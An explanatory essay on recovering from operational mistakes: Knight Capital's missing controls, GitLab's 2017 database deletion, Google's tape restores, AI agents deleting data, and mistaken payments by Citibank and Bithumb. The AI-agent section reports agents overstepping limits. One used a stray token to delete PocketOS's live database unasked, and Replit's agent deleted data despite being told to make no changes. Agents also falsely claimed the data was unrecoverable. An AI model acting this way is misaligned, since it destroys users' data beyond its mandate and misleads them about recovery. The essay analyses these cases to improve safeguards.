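Most of Knight's safeguards acted before orders reached the router. The SEC concentrated on the controls missing at the router and after it. The simplest of these was a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Even a crude check would have detected the mismatch between the 212 orders going in and the millions coming out. Knight did limit an order's price to within 9.5% of the best price available when the router received it, but that couldn't stop a large number of orders at ordinary prices. The limit also didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened,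 including the 212.

Knight also lacked a firm-wide capital limit that would block new orders when its total exposure became too large. The account that accumulated the positions on August 1 had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight relied on a monitoring program that recorded positions after trades had happened. The program sent no automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. It also didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. If the $6.65 billion position had grown at a steady rate, it would have passed $2 million in about a second. No human could have reacted that quickly, but someone could have stopped the trading well before the 45 minutes were over. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic stop for certain strategies, so the firm knew how to build one.

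The third gap was that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to a serious incident, so its engineers tried to repair the router with no rule requiring them to disconnect it first. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Such a rule has to be set beforehand, because someone deciding at 9:35 whether to halt a large part of the firm's business will naturally want to understand the problem first.

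In October 2012 the SEC held a meeting on whether exchanges should be able to stop a firm from trading. Exchanges could already pause all trading in a single stock after a sharp price move, but stopping Knight would have required blocking one firm's trades in every stock. Under the proposed "kill switch", an exchange would suspend a firm that exceeded a set number of trades in a given period. The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012) reports broad support for the idea, with some disagreement over who should activate the switch. Lou Steinberg of the broker TD Ameritrade thought automatic switches could be more harmful than manual ones, because they are software and can malfunction too. Jamil Nazrali of the investment firm Citadel wanted firms to have a separate connection to the exchange for cancelling their open orders, which would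 be useful when the normal connection runs through the faulty system.

Steinberg's worry is fair, since a false alarm could leave a planned set of trades half finished. But a manual switch would have depended on the same people who spent 45 minutes looking for the fault. An automatic limit set far above normal trading would rarely trip by mistake and would still have stopped Knight early. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* notes that regulators now require investment firms to observe order limits and be able to pause trading immediately in an emergency.

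Knight could have learned this from an earlier, smaller loss. In October 2011, it used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices in the real market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting the quoting system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its recovery checklist.

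These were sensible fixes for that system, but the SEC found them too narrow because they were designed to prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring". Knight hadn't asked whether it could stop mistaken orders from any system, whatever the cause. None of the three changes applied to the router, which failed ten months later, during market hours and with no test data involved. An automatic limit on all orders the firm sent to the market could have covered both failures.

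The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an outside consultant to review its controls, including how it released software and when it blocked orders. By then Knight belonged to KCG Holdings, which was formed by the merger. Schapiro thought the case had an "outsized impact" on other trading firms, which had begun asking what would happen to them in the same position.

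## Restoring deleted data: GitLab in 2017

Deleted data should be easier to restore than Knight's trades were to reverse, because an organisation with a good copy doesn't need anyone else's consent. On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted the main database of GitLab.com. The company had planned several ways to restore lost data, and all of them failed. It recovered most of the data only because someone had copied the database that afternoon for a different reason.

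### How an engineer deleted the wrong copy

The database held user accounts, comments, project records and issues, which are reports of bugs and tasks. The code was stored separately. A primary server did all the work, and a secondary server kept a copy in case the primary failed. The primary logged every change and the secondary applied the logged changes to its copy, a process called replication.

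At about 17:20 UTC, according to GitLab, an engineer copied the live database into staging, the company's test environment, to test a way of spreading the load over several servers. An automatic job did this every day at 01:00, but the engineer wanted fresher data. By about 19:00 the database was under heavy load and many users couldn't post comments. GitLab suspected spam. It later found that some of the load came from a background job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account and everything attached to it, after a troll had reported the employee for abuse.

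The secondary fell behind under this load. The primary discards old parts of its log, and by about 23:00 it had discarded some that the secondary still needed. GitLab didn't archive the log anywhere else, so the secondary couldn't catch up. The usual remedy is to empty the secondary's data directory and run the program pg_basebackup, which copies the whole database from the primary. An engineer emptied the directory, but the copying didn't start. The team changed two connection settings on the primary, and after that pg_basebackup hung without printing anything.

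This was normal. Simon Riggs, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, explained the next day in EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017) that the program first waits for the primary to write its recent changes to disk, which typically takes about four minutes. One of GitLab's engineers knew about the silent wait but wasn't around that evening, and GitLab's own instructions didn't explain it clearly. The engineer doing the repair had meant to sign off at around 23:00 local time but stayed on because of the replication trouble, according to GitLab's notes from the day after the deletion (2017).

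The engineer guessed that the earlier attempts had left something behind in the secondary's directory and tried to delete the directory again, but this time ran the command on the primary. The engineer noticed after a second or two and stopped it at 23:27, when only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained.

Less than a month later, in *gitlab post-mortem*, Hagander (2017) accepted a patch that makes pg_basebackup print a message while it waits if the user has asked for detailed output, as GitLab's engineers had. Riggs also recommended managing replication with a script that checks whether it is running on the secondary. GitLab changed its command prompts to show more clearly which server an engineer is using, but otherwise concentrated on recovery, arguing that blocking one dangerous command does nothing about disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. Those risks are a good reason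 to have backups, but they don't justify leaving out a check that takes a few lines of code.

### Why the planned copies were no use

The secondary would have been the nearest copy, but the engineers had just emptied it. It had been only about 4 GB behind the primary, so its data would probably have been much fresher than anything they found later. The repair procedure deleted the old copy before a new one existed. Renaming the old directory instead would have preserved the data, if the disk had room for both copies.

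Replication is a poor substitute for a backup. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, warns that automatic replication pushes a mistaken deletion to every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. GitLab's engineer had deleted the database's underlying files, and replication doesn't pass on that kind of deletion. A delete command run inside the database would have reached a healthy secondary almost immediately.

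GitLab also exported the database every 24 hours with pg_dump and stored the result with Amazon, but the engineers found that storage empty. GitLab's software included tools for two versions of PostgreSQL, 9.2 and 9.6, and chose between them by checking the database's data directory. The export ran on an application server, which had no such directory, so the software defaulted to 9.2. Because the database used 9.6, pg_dump stopped with an error. GitLab suspected that an automatic clean-up had removed the older exports.

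The job did send an email about each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they didn't meet DMARC, a standard for checking that a message comes from the domain it names. GitLab's staff therefore never received the warnings, unlike Knight's staff, who had ignored theirs. Any alert sent only on failure has this weakness, because people who receive no email can't tell whether the backups are working or the alert is broken.

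The third route was disk snapshots on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A snapshot records the contents of a whole disk at one moment. GitLab had switched snapshots on for its file servers but not for its database servers, partly because restoring one could be very slow (a restore had once taken over a week) and partly because it assumed its other backups were sufficient. Nobody had checked that assumption by restoring a backup. GitLab explained that the procedure had "no ownership", so nobody was responsible for testing it.

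### What the 17:20 snapshot saved

That left the copies made for staging. The latest automatic copy was almost a day old, but the engineer had made one manually at 17:20. GitLab restored the manual copy and lost the changes made in the roughly six hours between then and the deletion. It estimated that it had lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

If users had created projects at a steady rate all day, GitLab would have lost about 18,000 projects by restoring the automatic copy, because it would have been missing the 22.5 hours from 01:00 to 23:30.

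The broken exports probably didn't add to the loss, because even a working daily export would have been older than the 17:20 snapshot unless it had run that evening. With one backup every 24 hours, a failure at a random moment destroys 12 hours of changes on average and almost 24 at worst. GitLab could have lost far less by archiving the primary's log. Engineers can start from any full backup and replay the archived log up to the moment before a mistake, which is known as point-in-time recovery. An archive would also have let the secondary catch up without anyone needing to delete anything.

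The recovery time, meaning how long it takes to get the service working again, was long because staging ran on cheap, slow disks. GitLab says that copying the data back took around 18 hours at about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, 300 GB should take about 11 hours, and GitLab doesn't explain the difference. Its timelines suggest the copy took closer to 16 hours, since the engineers seem to have started at about 01:00 and had the database back at 17:00, but that still implies an average of only 42 megabits per second.

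For a service with a 99.9% availability target, 18 hours of downtime would use up 25 months of error budget, but the missing comments wouldn't count against that budget because availability doesn't measure data loss.

### Putting an old copy back into service

The best available copy of the database, the staging copy, had no webhooks, which GitLab's users set up to send automatic messages to other systems when something happens in a project. The staging process deletes webhooks from each copy so that a test can't accidentally send messages to customers' systems. To recover them, the engineers had to go back to the original snapshot, load it into a separate database without the deletion step, export the webhooks and import them into the restored database.

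GitLab also had to keep new records from reusing the numbers of lost ones. PostgreSQL assigns these numbers from counters, and the restore set the counters back to their values at 17:20. The next new project could then have received the same number as a lost project created at 17:21, and a customer's software that still used that number would have reached a stranger's project. GitLab moved every counter forward by 100,000, about 20 times the number of projects it had lost.

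The code storage had lost nothing, so the database was now six hours older than the code it described. Some merge requests (proposals to add changes to a project's main code) appeared as open even though users had already merged them. Projects created after 17:20 still had their code but no database record. GitLab used the code to rebuild basic records for them, without issues or merge requests, which partly restored some of the 5,000 lost projects. Google warns that separate, uncoordinated backups cause this kind of mismatch, and the people doing the recovery must then work out how restored data relates to live data.

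The database had also lost its records of some pipelines, which are automated jobs that test and publish code. GitLab told users that these pipelines had most likely run already, and advised them to create and run new ones. Running a pipeline twice is fine if it rebuilds a website, but one that emails customers about a new release could send the email twice, the same problem as with Google's newsletter job.

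### Google's restores from tape

On February 27, 2011, Gmail lost a significant amount of its users' data, more than its internal copies could recover, so Google restored the data from tape. Google had never used the tape system on live customer data at that scale, but its staff had simulated such a restore many times and could therefore estimate how long the work would take. They recovered more than 99% of the data before the estimated time and all of the accounts within several hours of it.

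Google's restore wasn't especially fast. The same chapter mentions a four-day Gmail incident in 2011, apparently this one, and Google later chose 24 hours as a starting point for how long is too long. GitLab's 18 hours was under that limit. The main difference is that Google had a complete copy that it already knew how to restore.

Google Music was a harder case. In March 2012 a user reported that some tracks no longer played. Engineers found that a program meant to remove tracks users had deleted was also removing tracks users wanted to keep. The program had first run a month earlier and had wrongly removed about 600,000 tracks belonging to 21,000 users. Only 436,223 of those tracks were backed up on tape.

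Google first requested 5,337 tapes from offsite storage. The storage vendor left out 1,862, and 17 were bad, but Google had written the backups with enough redundancy to allow for that. Google had held its annual disaster exercise only weeks before, and its technicians knew from such exercises that loading tapes by hand was hundreds of times faster than using the tape libraries' robots. Users had these tracks back in just under seven days.

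The other 161,000 or so tracks had disappeared before anyone backed them up. Most were purchases or promotions, so Google could replace them from its store. Users had uploaded the rest and still had the originals, so Google had their Google Music software upload the files again. Neither company could have recovered everything from its backups alone, and both filled some of the gaps from copies that weren't made as backups.

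### A procedure for backups that can be restored

An operator should first keep copies that a single mistake can't reach, whether it comes from an engineer, a bug or an AI agent. O'Reilly's *Engineering for Data Durability* recommends backups that are both logically and physically separate from the live data. Google also recommends keeping the copies on different kinds of storage, since a fault in a disk driver is unlikely to affect tape. GitLab now takes a full backup every hour and archives the log continuously, according to its backup policy. GitLab's *Database* sets a maximum recovery time of eight hours and promises recovery to any moment in the past 14 days.

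GitLab also runs a replica that deliberately stays eight hours behind the live database. GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) describes how this helped after a user accidentally deleted a label from one of the company's own projects, which also removed it from every issue that carried it. Engineers paused the replica before it reached the deletion, moved it forward to just before that moment, and copied the label and its links back into the live database. The repair took 90 minutes, while fetching a full backup alone would have taken about five hours. Because the engineers restored only the missing records, they avoided the later-writer problem and kept everything users had done since.

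Next, the operator should regularly restore the backups from start to finish. Google advises that you know you can recover your recent data only if you actually do it, because a backup can be empty or too slow to restore without anyone noticing. GitLab began with a recurring manual test that it named Backup Appreciation Day (*Backup Appreciation Day 2017-08-31*, 2017). Under its disaster recovery policy, an automatic job now restores the main databases every day and runs queries on the result. In quarterly exercises, staff also measure the recovery time and recovery point they can achieve.

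Alarms should go off when no success is reported. GitLab's *walgBaseBackupDelayed, WALGBaseBackupFailed* describes an alert that fires if the newest full backup is more than 30 hours old. Each restore test also has to check in with an outside service, which pages staff if the check-ins stop, according to GitLab's *PostgreSQL Backups*. With this arrangement, the rejected emails of 2017 would have set off the alarm, because a missing report is treated as a failure.

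Finally, a named person or team has to be responsible for backups and restore tests, which may be harder to arrange than writing a script that restores a database every night. An undated GitLab ticket, *GPRD Backups are not being restored properly*, reports that restore tests had been failing for more than two weeks. The tests and monitoring had detected the fault, but it remained. "Assign an owner for data durability" was the last item on GitLab's list of repairs in 2017, and *FY26*, a recent GitLab roadmap, still includes documenting who owns disaster recovery.

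An operator who does all four things will still lose some data. GitLab accepts losing up to 60 seconds of changes if the primary fails, and it doesn't back up cached or queued data. Faults that go unnoticed for a long time are more worrying. In a study of 19 recoveries at Google, the hardest involved low-level corruption or deletion that people found weeks or months after the buggy software was released. The Google Music fault went unnoticed for a month, longer than the 14 days GitLab promises to cover.

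Customers who delete their own projects may also be unable to get them back. GitLab's *Deleted Project Restoration* tells staff to generally refuse restoration requests unless GitLab caused the loss. It says to allow four to six days of effort to restore one project, with no guarantee of full recovery. This is one reason to use soft delete, which keeps deleted data for a while before destroying it.

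Restoring a backup also does not retract what the system sent out after the recovery point. If someone opened an issue at 20:00 that evening and a webhook reported it to another company's system, that company still had the message the next day, although GitLab had lost the issue.

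## Recovering data that an AI agent has deleted

GitLab's engineer ran the command to delete a database directory on the wrong server. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent made a similar mistake at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car-rental firms. The agent deleted the live database and apparently its backups. The story had already spread when Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, recovered the data three days later.

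### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote the first detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it ran into mismatched login credentials. Though nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway's servers.

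The agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, to delete a volume. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent Railway a single volumeDelete request with the identifier of the volume that held the live database. Railway required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

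Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it and got the software running again. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars they had booked, but the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories from Stripe, a payments company. Stripe was still billing firms that had signed up in the previous three months, although the restored database had no accounts for them.

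Railway's report, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, confirms the request and the stray token but disputes Crane's complaint that every Railway token had full powers. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and PocketOS's token covered its whole account. Those limits might not have helped much, because they control where a token works, and a token for managing the live service's domains presumably has to work on the live service. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, which is what Crane asked for.

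They also disagree about the backups. Abdelwahab explains that the request set off a chain of deletions, which made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard. Railway separately keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up any backups, in case it loses hardware or a whole data centre. These are the most likely source of PocketOS's recovered data, though Abdelwahab doesn't say so outright. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane posted on April 27 that Railway's chief executive had confirmed the recovery. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of its data back.

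The agent's request had removed or hidden every recent copy of the data that PocketOS knew about, but Railway had another. The data came back on Monday, too late to help the customers who had been at rental desks on Saturday. Restoring it also created a later-writer problem, because any bookings that firms had entered over the weekend existed only in the three-month-old copy that PocketOS was running in the meantime, and someone had to merge them with the recovered data.

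### Soft delete, and the replies that contradict it

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of accident. When a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway used soft delete, which kept the data for 48 hours. But requests through the API, which scripts and agents use, destroyed the volume immediately. Abdelwahab announced that Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, including those made through the API, and that it also delays deleting the backups.

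On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer used the same request to delete one of two volumes attached to a database and picked the wrong one. The customer asked on Railway's help forum for any surviving copy (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*), and a Railway employee answered that API deletions were immediate and permanent. That answer matched Railway's documentation at the time but is hard to reconcile with the chief executive's first response to Crane, that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". A forum reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, apparently written by Railway staff around April 27, confirms the new two-day grace period.

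On June 18, about seven weeks after the announcement, whoszsubham (2026), in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, reported deleting a live project with Railway's command-line tool. Someone writing as Railway staff replied that deletions through the tool or the API take effect "immediately and permanently", and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The data might still be recoverable only if Railway's clean-up process hadn't yet reached the underlying storage, and the thread closed without showing whether it had.

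The person who replied on the forum may have been repeating an outdated rule, or the change may have covered requests to delete a volume but not the deletion of a whole project. A customer can check in a few minutes by creating a volume with no important data on it, deleting it the way an agent would, and trying to recover it. The result is better evidence than the announcement or the forum reply.

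Even when it works as announced, this kind of soft delete protects only against the deletion of whole volumes. In May, docrocket-mad lost data to a command run inside the database, as described in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The volume still existed, so a delay on deleting volumes made no difference. Someone replied that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made backups. The customer then pointed to Abdelwahab's report and asked for the disaster backups. The request was fair, but Railway describes those backups as protection against its own disasters and doesn't promise to restore them on request. Crane's post had attracted a lot of attention, which may have helped PocketOS.

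The recovery window must also be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. A volume that an agent deletes on Friday afternoon is permanently lost by Sunday afternoon. Two days is long enough for a live database, because customers complain within minutes, but an archive that nobody opens until Monday needs a longer window.

### What saved the data in other cases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people build and host apps in a browser, when the agent deleted his live database. He had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. These details come from Lemkin's posts on X, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and said that users could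 restore a whole project from Replit's backups with one click. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, got a similarly wrong answer from Claude after asking it to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. He came back from lunch to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted the current syllabus and a year of notes, and that nobody could restore them. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) gives the message in Polish translation. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Baude recovered the files through Dropbox. Dropbox copies deletions between devices, as replication does, but it also keeps deleted files on its own servers for a while, which is another example of soft delete. This case rests on Baude's own account, although he did post the message.

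A developer who reported losing 48,218 files in September 2026 was less fortunate. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to refresh a mirror, or duplicate, of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script couldn't do that, so the agent wrote another one to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

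Git stored the project's version history in a folder inside the project, and the script damaged that as well. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. The developer admitted to having no current copy on a remote server. The mechanism is plausible, but the figures for the loss come from this one anonymous developer, and nobody has independently confirmed them. The developer has since deleted the original Reddit post, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes.

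The most widely repeated case of autumn 2026 probably didn't involve an AI agent. In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had wiped the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, notes that the claim came from unnamed sources. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. TV4 has an interest in how the story sounds, but admitting to a failed backup isn't obviously more flattering than blaming an agent. The raw footage survived, so the editors can cut the season again, but they lost their finished edit and TV4 postponed the November premiere to 2027.

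An agent's own logs can sometimes serve as a backup. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, the developer buildersitch describes losing files to a Git command that rewrote the project's history and then cleared out the old versions. Claude Code had logged each file it read, wrote or edited, and buildersitch rebuilt most of the files from those logs in a few hours, but not the Git history. This worked because Claude had written the project. The logs would have contained little of Baude's lecture notes unless Claude had read them in full.

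### What agents change

An AI agent can move quickly through the steps that lead to a destructive command, which leaves people less time to intervene. The script in the September case deleted about 540 files a second, but a command typed by a person can be just as destructive, as GitLab's engineer found. GitLab's team, however, spent hours on its replication trouble, and at any point a colleague might have asked why someone was emptying a directory. PocketOS's agent went from a login error to a deletion without consulting anyone, and Baude was at lunch.

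Agents also use credentials that nobody gave them for the job. PocketOS's agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it, where an engineer would usually have wondered whose it was. This is a problem for schemes that label an agent's tools in advance, such as Waghmare and Sufi's, because deleting volumes wasn't on any list of tools that PocketOS had approved. An agent that can run commands and read files can, in effect, do anything that the tokens it finds allow. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's own server for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of actions and leaves no tokens on the disk. He claims that an agent therefore can't "go rogue", but this is true only if there are no older tokens on the same machine.

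People can often tell test systems from live ones more easily than software can. PocketOS's agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour, given when asked, is weak evidence of the cause, but this one is consistent with what happened. In the September case, the boundary was a junction that looked like a folder. People also make this mistake, as antjanlaban did with two volumes attached at the same location, so names and warnings are of limited help. Using a separate account for the live system, with credentials that aren't on the test machine, doesn't depend on anyone reading a label correctly.

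An agent's statement that data is gone for good is poor evidence. Replit's agent and Baude's both said data was lost when it could be recovered. An agent can check only what its tools reach, and the copies people recover from tend to be elsewhere, such as on Dropbox's servers or at Railway's second site. The statement therefore means only that the agent found no copy where it could look. Someone who believes it may give up and let a 48-hour recovery window run out, or save new work over the old data. An agent's assurance that a backup exists deserves no more trust, especially since GitLab's whole team was wrong about its own backups.

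### What to do after an agent deletes something

The first step is to stop the agent, even if it has admitted the mistake and is offering to repair it. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after an error and sometimes make it worse. In August 2026, an agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an earlier error, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Other sessions may keep running after the chat is closed, so the owner should also revoke every token the agent could have found. The session logs are worth keeping because they show which commands ran and may contain the missing files.

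The next step is to preserve the disks. Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where its contents are, and the contents stay until something overwrites them. On a personal computer, this means shutting the machine down and having someone copy the whole disk before they try any recovery program. This should happen quickly, because solid-state drives may erase deleted data on their own. Git similarly keeps abandoned versions until a clean-up removes them, and buildersitch lost the history because the command ran that clean-up immediately.

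Customers of a cloud service can't unplug the disk, so they have to contact the provider at once and ask it to suspend any clean-up of the deleted storage. Questions about soft delete, snapshots and disaster backups should come after that. Crane reached Railway within ten minutes. The request from whoszsubham is a good model. It included the identifiers of the deleted project, the time of deletion, the location of the database file and the last moment when everything worked. In it, whoszsubham also explained that a new project with the same name held only a maintenance page, and asked Railway not to restore anything into it. The page stored no data, so nothing would need to be merged later.

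Someone should look for copies of the deleted data that the agent couldn't reach. These may be on a colleague's laptop, in a file-sharing service, in sent emails or with a payment company. People should put any copies they find in a separate place and compare them with the current data before merging anything.

Recovery is much easier if someone has deliberately kept a copy out of the agent's reach. A copy is out of reach only if no credential on the agent's machine can delete or overwrite it. A second folder or a permanently attached drive doesn't qualify, and neither does Git history stored inside the project. A remote Git repository qualifies only if the agent isn't allowed to overwrite its history. Railway now advises customers with live databases to use its volume backups and point-in-time recovery, and also to export the database regularly to storage they control. The export job should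 have a credential that can add new files but can't remove old ones. An agent that finds this credential can fill the storage with junk, but it can't delete earlier copies.

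## Recovering payments and correcting messages sent in error

PocketOS got its bookings back because Railway still had another copy. A mistaken payment cannot be restored from a copy because the money is in someone else's account, even though the sender's records may show exactly what went wrong.

A bank balance is a record of what the bank owes its customer. If a bank credits the wrong customer and the money is still in the account, the bank can usually correct the mistake with a second entry in its own books. Once it has wired the money to another bank, the receiving bank owes that money to its own customer, and the sending bank can't change the receiving bank's books. The sending bank can ask the recipient to return the money, but if the recipient refuses, it has to go to court.

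### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On August 11, 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent almost $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. The bank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon and passed the company's payments on to the lenders. It had intended to send them about $7.8 million in interest that day. The trial court's findings, reproduced in Justia's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, describe how the error happened.

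Some of Revlon's lenders were exchanging their part of its loan for part of a newer one. In Flexcube, Citibank's payment software, the easiest way to handle the exchange was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were paying it off, then direct the $894 million principal that Revlon still owed to an internal "wash account". Flexcube sent every payment out by wire unless someone overrode that setting. To override it, staff had to enter the wash account's number in the PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND fields. The employee who set up the payment filled in only PRINCIPAL, so Flexcube wired the principal out of the bank.

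Citibank required three people to approve the transaction, but all three believed that one field was enough, so the second and third repeated the first person's error. A final warning showed that funds would leave the bank but not how much. The staff expected $7.8 million to leave, so one of them clicked "yes". The principal went to 315 lenders, and each received exactly what Revlon owed it, three years before the loan was due. Citibank could have moved the money back the next morning if it had gone to the wrong internal account.

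Citibank discovered the error at about 9 a.m. the next day, during a routine comparison of payments. Its staff first suspected a software fault. They began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m., some 20 hours after sending it. According to the Second Circuit's 2022 appeal ruling, *Citibank v. Brigade*, about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million, or 43% of the principal. Ten investment firms acting for another 126 lenders kept about $500 million. Revlon's finances were so poor that its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so returning the $500 million would have left these firms with debt worth $100 million to $150 million.

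Citibank began suing within a week, and the court temporarily barred the lenders from moving the money. The order mattered because a later victory would have been worth much less if the lenders had already paid the money out to their own investors.

New York law generally requires people to return a mistaken payment, unless they have relied on it so heavily that repayment would be unjust. There is an exception called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep the money if three things are true:

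- The payment settles a genuine debt.
- The creditor did nothing to mislead the payer.
- The creditor had no notice of the mistake.

In February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the lenders met all three conditions. The sums matched the debt to the penny, and he thought it would have been "borderline irrational" to suspect such a sophisticated bank of an unprecedented error. Precedent also required him to judge the lenders by what they knew when the money arrived, before Citibank asked for it back. He doubted that the result would have been the same without that precedent.

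The exception sensibly spares people who receive money they are owed from having to keep it untouched in case the sender asks for it back. Traders who dealt with Knight similarly needed to know that their trades would stand. But the assumption that nobody could have suspected an error looks weak. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), by a lawyer who had worked on a brief favouring Citibank's position, counts five publicly reported mistaken wires since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars. The lenders also had Citibank's interest statements, one of which listed a payment of $29,544.59 to a fund that received $3,411,436.99.

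The Second Circuit overturned the ruling in September 2022, holding that the lenders had notice of the mistake and weren't yet entitled to repayment. In the precedent Furman had followed, the debt was already due and the lender had asked for its money, but Revlon's loan had three years to run. Four of the ten firms had learned of the payment before Citibank's first notice reached them, yet none of the ten contacted Citibank or Revlon to ask about it.

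The appeal decision came 25 months after the payment. Revlon had filed for bankruptcy three months before the decision, so if the lenders had won, Citibank would probably have had to try to recover the money from a bankrupt company.

### Bithumb's bitcoin credits

On February 6, 2026, Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, made a mistake almost 50 times as large and corrected nearly all of it the same day. It meant to give 249 promotion winners a total of about 620,000 won, or a little over $420, but an employee entered the unit as bitcoin. The winners' accounts showed 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $44 billion according to Reuters' *South Korean crypto firm accidentally sends $44 billion in bitcoins to users* (2026).

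Most of those coins did not exist. Bithumb held only about 42,000, its chief executive told a parliamentary committee, according to Insurance Journal's *South Korea Crypto Exchange Bithumb Says System Flaws Led to $40 Billion* (2026). The exchange was supposed to check each transfer against its holdings, but the check failed, largely because updates to its balances lagged by about 24 hours. Because the mistaken credits were entries in Bithumb's own ledger, it could reverse them without anyone's consent. It blocked trading and withdrawals on the affected accounts within 35 minutes, and by the end of the day it had taken back 99.7% of the coins.

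The other 0.3% was harder to recover because users had sold it. *Bithumb mobilizes to recover mistakenly paid Bitcoin, considers legal action* (Financial News, 2026) reports that authorities counted 86 users who sold mistakenly credited bitcoins, 1,788 in total. Bithumb couldn't simply delete those coins, because other customers had paid for them, so it supplied the same number from its own holdings.

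Bithumb then tried to recover what the sellers had received. Much of this was still at the exchange as won or other cryptocurrencies, and Bithumb recovered most of it. At 4:30 the next morning, it was still missing the equivalent of 125 bitcoins, or about 13 billion won. Users had apparently spent about 10 billion of this on other cryptocurrencies and moved about 3 billion to their bank accounts. Staff contacted them one by one to ask for it back. Coins that users move off an exchange are even harder to recover, because nobody can normally reverse a blockchain transfer.

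Four users refused to return the mistaken payments, and Bithumb sued them in March. It has won three of the cases, and those judgments are final (박, 2026, *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고*). The court is due to decide the fourth and largest, for about 430 million won, on January 19, 2027. The four claims add up to about 640 million won, roughly 5% of what was missing on the first morning, so Bithumb seems to have recovered most of the rest without going to court.

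Bithumb's legal position was simpler than Citibank's because it didn't owe these users any bitcoin. It had advertised prizes of 2,000 to 50,000 won, so anyone who received 2,000 bitcoins could tell that something was wrong. South Korea's Civil Act requires people to return gains they have no legal basis to keep (홍, *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목*, 2026). The head of the country's Financial Supervisory Service said users should in principle return the bitcoin itself. The price on Bithumb briefly fell to 81.1 million won and later recovered to 104.5 million, so someone who sold at the lowest price would have had to add 23.4 million won to buy back each coin. In one of the August judgments, however, the court ordered the user to return the sale proceeds (The Block, *Bithumb wins lawsuit over proceeds from 620,000 BTC fat-finger error*, 2026).

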